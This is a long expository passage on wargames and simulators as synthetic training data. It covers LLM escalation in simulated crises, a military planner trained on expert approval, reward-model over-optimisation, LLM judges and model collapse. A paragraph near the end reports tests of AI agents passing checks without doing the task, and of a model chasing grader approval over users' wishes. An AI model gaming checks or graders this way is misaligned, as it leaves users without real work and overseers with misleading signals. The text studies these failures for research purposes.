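SocioHack's developers could compare its loopholes with the amendments that regulators later made, but international crises have no comparable answer key. Major crises are rare, nobody sees what a different response would have led to, and historians can argue for decades about whether the actual response succeeded. Governments have long used wargames to make up for this lack of evidence. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these games as "a form of synthetic data".

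A wargame starts with a scenario that sets out the forces, recent events and what each side knows. Players take roles, often in teams, and choose their moves from a menu or in their own words. During adjudication, a control group called the white cell decides what the moves lead to and prepares the next round. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that much of a game's value comes from the debrief, in which players explain why they acted as they did.

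| Part of a wargame | Stage of a synthetic pipeline |
| --- | --- |
| Scenario | Starting state |
| One side's moves | The policy's actions |
| The opposing players and the white cell | Simulator |
| Record of the game | Trajectory |
| Debrief and expert judgement | Evaluation |

The white cell (a wargame's umpires) can rule on whether a blockade holds, but not on whether holding it was worth the risk of war. The opposing players are part of the simulator, so a policy trained in such games learns how those players respond. If language models play the opponents, training is useful only if the models respond roughly as people would.

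### Language models and people in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compares 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same crisis game. In the game, a US carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each human team first recommended rules of engagement, including whether to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommended a response. In each simulated game, a single model wrote a discussion among six players and then gave their choices.

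The two moves offered 21 possible actions. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, therefore came closest to the experts by this count, but the count treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 was also the model most likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, and it did so more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

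The simulated teams rarely disagreed, and the researchers describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their actions. This would be a serious problem for training, because a developer who asked these models for fifty different adversaries might get fifty that behave the same way.

The three models are now obsolete. Newer models would not change the fact that the first move had no effect on the second scenario, so no player had to deal with the consequences of an earlier choice.

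*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four simulations, three of which had two rounds. The human players were MBA students, not experts. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and options. The table shows how often they chose exactly the same action as the students.

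| Model | Round 1 (63 choices) | Round 2 (45 choices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, no model was clearly better than chance. The drop between rounds is partly an artefact, because the simulation with the highest agreement of the four, about a wildfire in the United States, had only one round and so counts only towards the first column. The study also has no figure for how often two groups of students would agree with each other, which is what the models' scores should be compared with.

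All six models, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. In an extreme example from *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a 2026 study of a simulated crisis over Greenland, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and justified coercive actions by citing international norms. An evaluator that gave much weight to such explanations could reward escalation because it was described in peaceful language.

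### Why do simulated leaders escalate?

An early experiment by Rivera and colleagues automated the entire game. Language models played eight nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025), and another language model generated the consequences (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear attack, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the escalation.

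Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other in 21 nuclear crises, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to this gap.

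The menu also had eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Payne's players would never have reached that settlement. Like Singh's robots, which had no example of a fall, a policy trained against these players would have no example of a concession that ended a crisis.

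Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the data.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the game instead. In their own simulated nuclear crisis, the AI players avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so their results can't settle whether the game is the cause. They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario,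 varying only the objectives and the format of the moves. More runs of an unchanged game would make the results more precise but wouldn't reveal the bias in them.

Other games have produced cautious AI players. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team kept escalating while the AI team played defensively. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a later game by the same institute, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in an Arctic crisis. Over five turns, ChatGPT divided the allied players with a combination of armed coast guard vessels, a ban on oil exports, staged video and an invented legal claim. But specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured, and it never made a nuclear threat. One likely reason is that its instructions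 included a penalty for escalation risk.

Small changes to a question can change a model's answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country being advised and the framing. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When a model answered the same question five times with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed in 43% of cases. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

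If a policy were trained against such players, the same move would draw a threat in one game and restraint in the next, for reasons unrelated to the crisis. The policy would also learn the effects of the language or the menu as if they were facts about foreign governments.

### A planner trained on expert approval

None of these studies trained a model on the games. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) describes a system that includes training. Its planner, GIPFEL-I, writes campaign plans of 20 to 50 pages. A second model, SANDKASTEN-I, generates wargame scenarios, plays the enemy and adjudicates more than 200 decisions an hour, compared with 15 to 22 for a person. Experts rated 100 of its scenarios for plausibility, giving them an average of 8.1 out of 10.

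The planner first learned from military doctrine, campaign histories and think-tank reports. It then learned to imitate 2,847 historical campaign plans that 47 senior strategists had annotated. For the RL stage, experts compared 12,340 pairs of plans for quality and adherence to doctrine. A smaller model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions supplied the reward. The simulated wargames are used to test and revise finished plans but don't affect this reward, so RL trained the planner to produce plans that experts prefer rather than plans that succeed in simulation.

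A panel of 47 strategists, from colonels to four-star officers, then rated plans on a scale from 1 to 10. GIPFEL-I averaged 8.42, human plans 7.89 and GPT-4 6.73. The paper reports that GIPFEL-I's lead over every alternative is statistically significant, but its published averages and standard deviations don't support this for the lead over human plans. With 47 ratings per system, as the reported test implies, the gap would have to be about 0.68 points to be significant in the standard comparison, and it is 0.53.

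The annotators and the panel match in number, rank and average experience, so they are probably the same people. If so, they graded a model trained on their own judgements. The paper also doesn't report whether the panel knew which plans came from the model.

Imanov and colleagues held out some texts to measure how well the planner predicts words, and some preference comparisons, on which the reward model agreed with the experts 78.4% of the time. They do not describe holding out the 127 test cases. They divide these into 89 historical and 38 synthetic cases in one passage, but describe all 127 as historical decisions from 1945 to 2020 in another. The training data covers 1900 to 2026, so the planner may have been trained on the outcomes of the historical cases. By the paper's figures, training processed 2.048 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from a collection of two billion, or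 about a thousand passes over every text, which would give the planner ample opportunity to memorise the texts.

The researchers published their method but withheld the model weights and what they call classified training data, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation.

Even a flawless panel study would measure only whether officers approve of a plan. Experienced officers can notice that a plan doesn't provide enough fuel or breaks the laws of war, but they can't observe whether it would have worked. If all 47 officers wrongly believe that a certain adversary will back down when it sees a show of force, averaging their ratings won't remove the error, and no crisis has occurred to reveal it. Rewarding adherence to doctrine makes this worse, because a plan that departs from doctrine for good reason loses marks.

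### Simulated crises as training data

One argument for training on simulated crises is cost. CSIS puts a typical analytical wargame for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and senior officials rarely have a day to spare for one. Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. They can also vary the scenario, whereas human designers, according to CSIS, tend to drift towards worst cases in which every choice leads to war. Most importantly, a policy could be trained on events that have happened once or never, such as a limited nuclear strike, and on how to stop a war after such a strike.

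Records of human play could help keep simulated players close to human behaviour, as they did for Diplodocus in Diplomacy. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) draws on about two terabytes of text from wargames on the MiaoSuan platform, played by tens of thousands of people and more than 1,000 AI agents. A US military tournament that Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* may produce more such records. But these records show only how people play when no lives are at stake. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human play would miss how strange people are.

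As in the bicycle firm's price war, an error about the other side's response can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose a threat is worth 10 if the other side backs down and −40 if it leads to fighting. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of backing down exceeds 80%. In a simulator where adversaries back down 95% of the time, a threat is worth +7.5 on average, and the policy learns to make threats. Against players who never back down, as in Payne's games, a threat is worth −40, and the policy learns never to make one. Choosing between these lessons requires knowing the real probability. That probability varies from crisis to crisis, and the historical record is too small to establish it.

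Past crises are also an unreliable test of a simulator, because the models were trained on accounts of them. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world. A simulator that repeats history like this would pass a test based on the real events of 1812 but be useless in a new crisis.

Panda and Reddie propose keeping people as the players and using language models to write scenarios, anticipate players' questions and analyse debriefs. This is the safest use because a human player can object to an implausible scenario, while a policy in training adapts to it.

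A policy could also be trained on these games more narrowly, by rewarding it for predicting its opponent's next action. Payne's players had to make this prediction before choosing their own action, and learned a turn later how far off they were. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation ladder where all-out nuclear war, the top rung, is 1,000. With human opponents, predictions could be scored against what people actually did, without a panel. This would reward the policy for understanding its opponent, but would not specify how it should act on that understanding.

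## Learned evaluators and what training against them does

GIPFEL-I, the military planner, got its reward from a model that predicted which of two plans an expert would prefer. Training against such an evaluator makes the policy favor whatever plans the evaluator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

### How developers build an evaluator

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. An expert reads two plans and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. The model assigns a number r to each plan, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

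P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If plan A has a score of 2 and plan B a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the expert chooses A. Training minimises −log P for the choices the experts made. The penalty is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if the expert chose B, so a choice the model considered unlikely changes it more.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them the same. A reward model can therefore rank five ways of entering a market without showing that all five would lose money. To reveal this, the bicycle firm would have to include staying out as one of the plans its experts compare.

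The second method is to prompt a language model to act as the judge. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train agents that use software tools. For each turn of a recorded conversation, GPT-5 writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with conditions for passing and weights that add up to 1. In one example, the payment on a van exceeds the customer's $500 target, and one question is whether the agent suggests a cheaper option. During training, a smaller model answers the questions, and the reward is the weighted share of passes.

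Yes-or-no questions protect GRPO from small amounts of noise in the judge's scores. Suppose four equally good plans score 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. Their standard deviation is only 0.007, so dividing by it gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, as if the plans differed in quality. With a checklist, all four would probably pass the same items, and the model would correctly learn nothing from them.

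The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained with checklists to the same model trained by imitation on the same conversations, and to the judge.

| Benchmark (score in %) | Imitation | RL with checklists | The judge's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, several turns | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

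The policy ended up scoring higher than its judge model on three of the four tests. This is possible because checking an answer against a written condition is easier than producing the answer, and because GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding each step instead of the whole trajectory. The policy learned faster at first, but training collapsed earlier because the step rewards added more of the judge's noise to the updates. Step rewards, such as those from EPO's process reward model, therefore need a more reliable judge than a single final score does.

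GPT-5 derives CM2's checklists from a recorded solution, so an agent that finds a better solution may fail the items. This weakness matters more in strategy than in customer service. A checklist based on a teacher's market-entry plan would mostly reward the bicycle firm's policy for resembling the teacher.

The third kind of evaluator is a *value model*, which learns from simulated results, as AlphaZero's did from finished games. Developers run many episodes, record the return z that follows each state s, and train a network to reduce (z − v(s))². The estimate that minimises this error is the average return, so luck cancels out over many runs but the simulator's mistakes remain. In the earlier price-war example, the simulator understates the risk of ruin, so with more runs a value model's estimate for undercutting would approach 6.8 instead of 4.2.

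### Why the winning plan disappoints

Even an evaluator that is right on average will overrate the plan it ranks first. Suppose the policy writes 100 plans whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator adds independent noise with the same variance. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan scores about 3.5.

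Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what that plan is really worth. With both averages at zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Here the fraction is one half, so the top-scoring plan is worth only about 1.8. The best of the 100 plans is worth about 2.5, but the evaluator usually fails to pick it. This shortfall is called *selection error*. A firm that budgets for 3.5 will be disappointed even though its evaluator has no bias.

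Searching through more plans still helps when the evaluator makes only this kind of selection error. With 10,000 plans, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so both the overestimate and the true quality grow. More searching can do harm if the evaluator also has a rare, large blind spot. For example, one plan in 1,000 might contain a confident revenue forecast that adds 10 points to its score, although the plan is only average.

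| Plans compared | Worth of the winner, noise only | Worth of the winner, with the blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The blind spot almost never matters in a search over 10 plans, but in a search over 10,000, one of the overrated plans nearly always gets the top score. The evaluator is therefore useful only for small searches. RL makes the problem worse because, besides finding overrated plans, it trains the policy to write more of them.

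### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Asking people to rate the policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They had this "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

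They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other was RL. To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.9 for n = 100. True quality, as scored by the gold model, followed the law

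quality = d(a − bd)

where a describes how quickly quality improves at first and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. By d = 8 it is back to 1.6, and at d = 10 the policy is no better than before training. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

The researchers chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results for n up to 60,000. RL followed a similar law, d(a − b log d), but moved the policy much further from its starting point. Selection moves the policy so slowly that reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers, so the decline is mainly a danger for RL.

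Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline smaller. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. GIPFEL-I's reward model had 12,340 comparisons, but the bicycle firm could hardly get 2,000 from people who know its market.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise lowers a, as in the example with 100 plans. The decline described by b comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

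The experiment treats the labels as correct and measures how far an evaluator departs from them. For strategy, the most important gap is between the labels and how good the plans actually are. A reward model could reproduce the judgements of 47 officers perfectly and still give a high score to a plan that would start a war, if the officers misjudged that plan. Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which the GPT-3-era models in the experiment could not do.

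### Evaluators and policies since then

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Practitioners still see the pattern in ordinary training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs where the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. Verbose, confident-sounding answers are a typical symptom.

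Some of the newest models rarely cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports tests by the security start-up Gray Swan of how often AI agents passed a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other companies did so in 10% or more.

A model with a low rate of cheating can still produce answers that appeal to a grader without breaking any rule, much as SocioHack's plans did, and a test for cheating would miss them. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes the same GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement.

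Language models' reliability as judges depends heavily on the task. Bavaresco (2025) compared them with human judges on many datasets and found them reliable on some, but the results varied with the property being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* found that both people and language models recovered the quality that experts had intended better by comparing two answers than by scoring each against a rubric. Comparing answers also took less than half the annotation time. Snorkel AI is a data company with a commercial interest in evaluation.

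### TASTE: judging proposals that nobody has carried out

Evaluators have to score research proposals, like strategic plans, before there are any results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. For each question, four researchers from a group of ten scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The initial scores were almost useless as a standard, because other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

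The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here.

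A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful if its mistakes were random. Its net signal would be a fifth of a perfect judge's (60% minus 40%), so training would be slow but would go in the right direction. The mistakes in TASTE, however, were not random, since swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

A bias towards proposals that closely answered the question was more damaging. The researchers had agreed not to focus on how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models had the same instructions but often focused on this anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with a shared question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models did 17 points better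 on those 18 pairs.

Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they most closely resemble the comparisons made in training, because GRPO compares several plans written for the same task. Training against an evaluator with this bias would teach the bicycle firm's policy to repeat the board's wording and cover every point in its brief. A plan that questioned the brief, perhaps by pointing out that the firm shouldn't enter this market at all, would score lower.

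The quality of the experts' labels is also unclear. They reflect agreement among researchers who spent minutes on each proposal, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research. The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, publications show what researchers chose to work on, which isn't always what was worth doing.

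Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, read the results and design more. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the compute, and each run cost about one thirtieth as much. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, a model that can correct a bad idea after an experiment needs much less foresight than one that must choose between two untried proposals, as the bicycle firm's evaluator must.

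### When one model writes, simulates and judges

Many pipelines use one model for several stages. In CM2, the same 30-billion-parameter model simulates the tools' responses and answers the checklist. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* uses language models as the user, the agent, the tools and the judge.

Using one model as generator, simulator and judge is cheap, but the three stages can share a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that large firms seldom respond to a small rival's price cuts. As generator, it writes situations in which a price cut looks tempting. As simulator, it has the large firm do nothing. As judge, it rates the large firm's inaction as plausible and gives the price cut a high score. The developer may take the agreement between stages as a sign of quality, although all three reflect the same error.

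Suppose the simulator wrongly leaves the rival passive in 10% of episodes. A judge that catches nine in ten of these errors would let only 1% of all episodes pass with an unearned reward, but a judge with the same wrong assumption about the rival built in would let all 10% pass. Training then makes those episodes more common, because undercutting a passive rival is profitable.

Keeping the facts outside the language models removes some mistakes the models share. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation* uses a separate record of the simulated world, which the tool simulator has to follow. Over 64,698 conversations, its scores for avoiding invented tool results reached 9.66 out of 10. CM2 replays the recorded tool response whenever the agent's request exactly matches the recorded one. Such records can keep a rival's price the same between messages, but they don't contain the rival's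 likely reaction to a price cut.

CM2's results also show that using one model twice doesn't necessarily ruin training. Its policy improved on benchmarks that weren't used in its training, so the training helped more than any shared errors hurt. There is no such benchmark for testing the bicycle firm's policy.

### Four possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, which helps to the extent that its errors differ from the simulator's. For example, a second customer model exposed the weakness of LOGIGEN's agents. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If the published literature on nuclear crises exaggerates governments' resolve, both the simulator and the new judge may have learned to exaggerate it.

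Developers can also average the scores of several judges. If each judge's noise has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two judges' errors is c, the noise in the average of k judges has a variance of c + (1 − c)/k. To show how much averaging can help, the table gives the true worth of the winning plan in the example with 100 plans.

| Correlation between errors | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
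| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

Four independent judges recover almost two thirds of the loss from noise. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number of judges recovers hardly any of it. Voting can also make a shared bias worse. The majority of three independent judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 25% of the time, as Fable 5 roughly was on pairs with a shared question. Developers can't measure the correlation between errors from the scores alone, because judges also agree when they are all correct.

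In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting from its initial version raised the proxy score at a given distance from that version, but did not improve true quality at that distance. The effect was like stopping training early, although they caution that other settings might give a different result. Stopping early is worthwhile if the developer knows when true quality peaks, but finding that point requires a measure of true quality. The penalty was more useful in Diplomacy, where it kept the policy close to a model of human play.

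Fresh human labels address the cause of the decline more directly. After some training, people compare the policy's new answers, and developers fit a new reward model that covers them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve, assuming that each round starts with the same coefficients and that the distances add up. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the law for RL, training to d = 8 against one reward model gives a quality of 1.3, below the peak of 1.8. Four rounds of d = 2, each with a new reward model, would give 5.8. The 5.8 figure comes from a calculation with optimistic assumptions, not an experiment, and new labels would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

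Labeling strategy data takes a lot of expert time. TASTE's procedure took about two hours per question, or 90 hours for the 92 usable pairs. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed 2,000 pairs to do much better than guessing. Collecting that many at TASTE's rate would take almost 2,000 hours, and training a new reward model in every round would require new labels each time.

It takes less of experts' time to have them review only the plans the evaluator scores highest after each round, since its errors collect there. If the experts' ratings fall while the evaluator's scores rise, the developer should stop training. The bicycle firm's managers could do this review in an afternoon. They would probably notice a plan that assumes a passive rival, but they couldn't tell which of two sensible prices would have kept the rival out of a price war.

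## Repeated training on generated data

A company that regularly retrains its policy will soon have far more simulated episodes than real ones, most of them generated by its own earlier models. Those models' errors and omissions can then pass into the next model, which generates the next batch of episodes.

### Nine generations of generated text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. They then had the model write continuations for passages throughout the collection, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that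 collection and repeated the cycle to a ninth generation.

In one version, the models trained on no real data after the first round. The paper gives the resulting loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. On either reading, the later models had much lower perplexity than the untrained model, which scored 115. In the other version, each round included a random 10% of the original data, and the loss in performance was minor. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

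The example outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. They were losing rare but real patterns and adding errors.

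Part of the narrowing occurs because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent common outputs even if the model is perfect.

### Why rare cases disappear first

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a die. Ten rolls have a 16% chance of producing no 2, and a new die weighted to match such rolls will never produce one. The same can happen to a rival's behaviour. Suppose one market entry in 200 provokes a ruinous price war. A batch of 300 simulated entries has a 22% chance of containing no price war, and a generator fitted to such a batch will put the probability of one at zero. Later rounds cannot bring the price war back without outside data. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this resampling continues indefinitely, only one outcome remains, and each outcome's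 chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. The price war would therefore disappear in 99.5% of cases.

Quantities such as the size of a rival's price cut lose variety too. Suppose these sizes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each round, a generator draws n samples, and the next generator adopts their mean x̄ and their maximum-likelihood variance:

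s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The samples always lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the exact relation is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = s² + (x̄ − μ)²

The left side has expected value σ², and (x̄ − μ)² has expected value σ²/n, so s² has expected value σ²(1 − 1/n). With 100 samples per round, the expected variance is multiplied by 0.99 each round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

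The variance in a typical run ends even lower, near 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with this corrected estimator. The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds it usually lies about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

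If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved, the frequency of price cuts more than two original standard deviations above average drops from 1 in 44 to 1 in 2,100. Larger batches slow the decline. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 rounds. But strategic situations have many features, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that synthetic samples cover the extremes less well as the number of dimensions grows. If a heavily indebted entrant, an aggressive rival and a pending tariff each appear independently in 10% of scenarios, only one scenario in 1,000 has all three.

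Rare cases often decide which strategy is best. In the earlier price-war example, undercutting the rival carried a 10% yearly risk of ruin and would have been the better plan only if that risk were below 6.7%. If a generator gradually loses the ruinous cases, the risk in its data will eventually fall below 6.7%, and the recommendation will switch to undercutting. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that average performance can look stable while rare patterns fade, so ordinary tests may miss the change.

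### Adding data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the early experiments unrealistically assumed that developers throw away old data. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the error on held-out stories rose. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's output, the error stayed level or fell. In the replacement runs, the error rose faster when sampling was less random, which supports the point about beam search.

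They also proved the difference for linear regression. With d features, T examples per round and noise variance σ², the first model's expected error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each round replaces the data, the squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds 1/i² times the first model's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

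| Rounds | Replace the data | More synthetic data each round, no original data | Keep everything and add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its origin. A growing dataset slows the decline, but the error stays bounded only when the dataset includes the original data.

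The two theorems are compatible because they assume different procedures. Shumailov's assumes that each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples produced by the previous one. Gerstgrasser's assumes that developers keep every example and add an equal-sized batch each round, and that the true relationship is linear. Neither procedure filters out bad examples.

Adding data worked better in some experiments than in others. When the model generated faces, the error still rose slowly, and the faces kept major features but lost details such as glasses. Strategic data could similarly keep rivals that cut prices and lose those that sue. The "original" children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment measures how well later models preserve the first dataset, not how well the dataset describes the world.

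*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) holds the total amount of data fixed and finds that a mixture of real and synthetic data generally remains worse than real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's bound, which limits the damage but doesn't imply that synthetic data is as good as real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, for a broader class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, accumulating data across rounds prevents collapse even as the real share approaches zero, provided that standard statistical assumptions hold and each round has enough samples. The paper also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily quickly even though the data accumulate.

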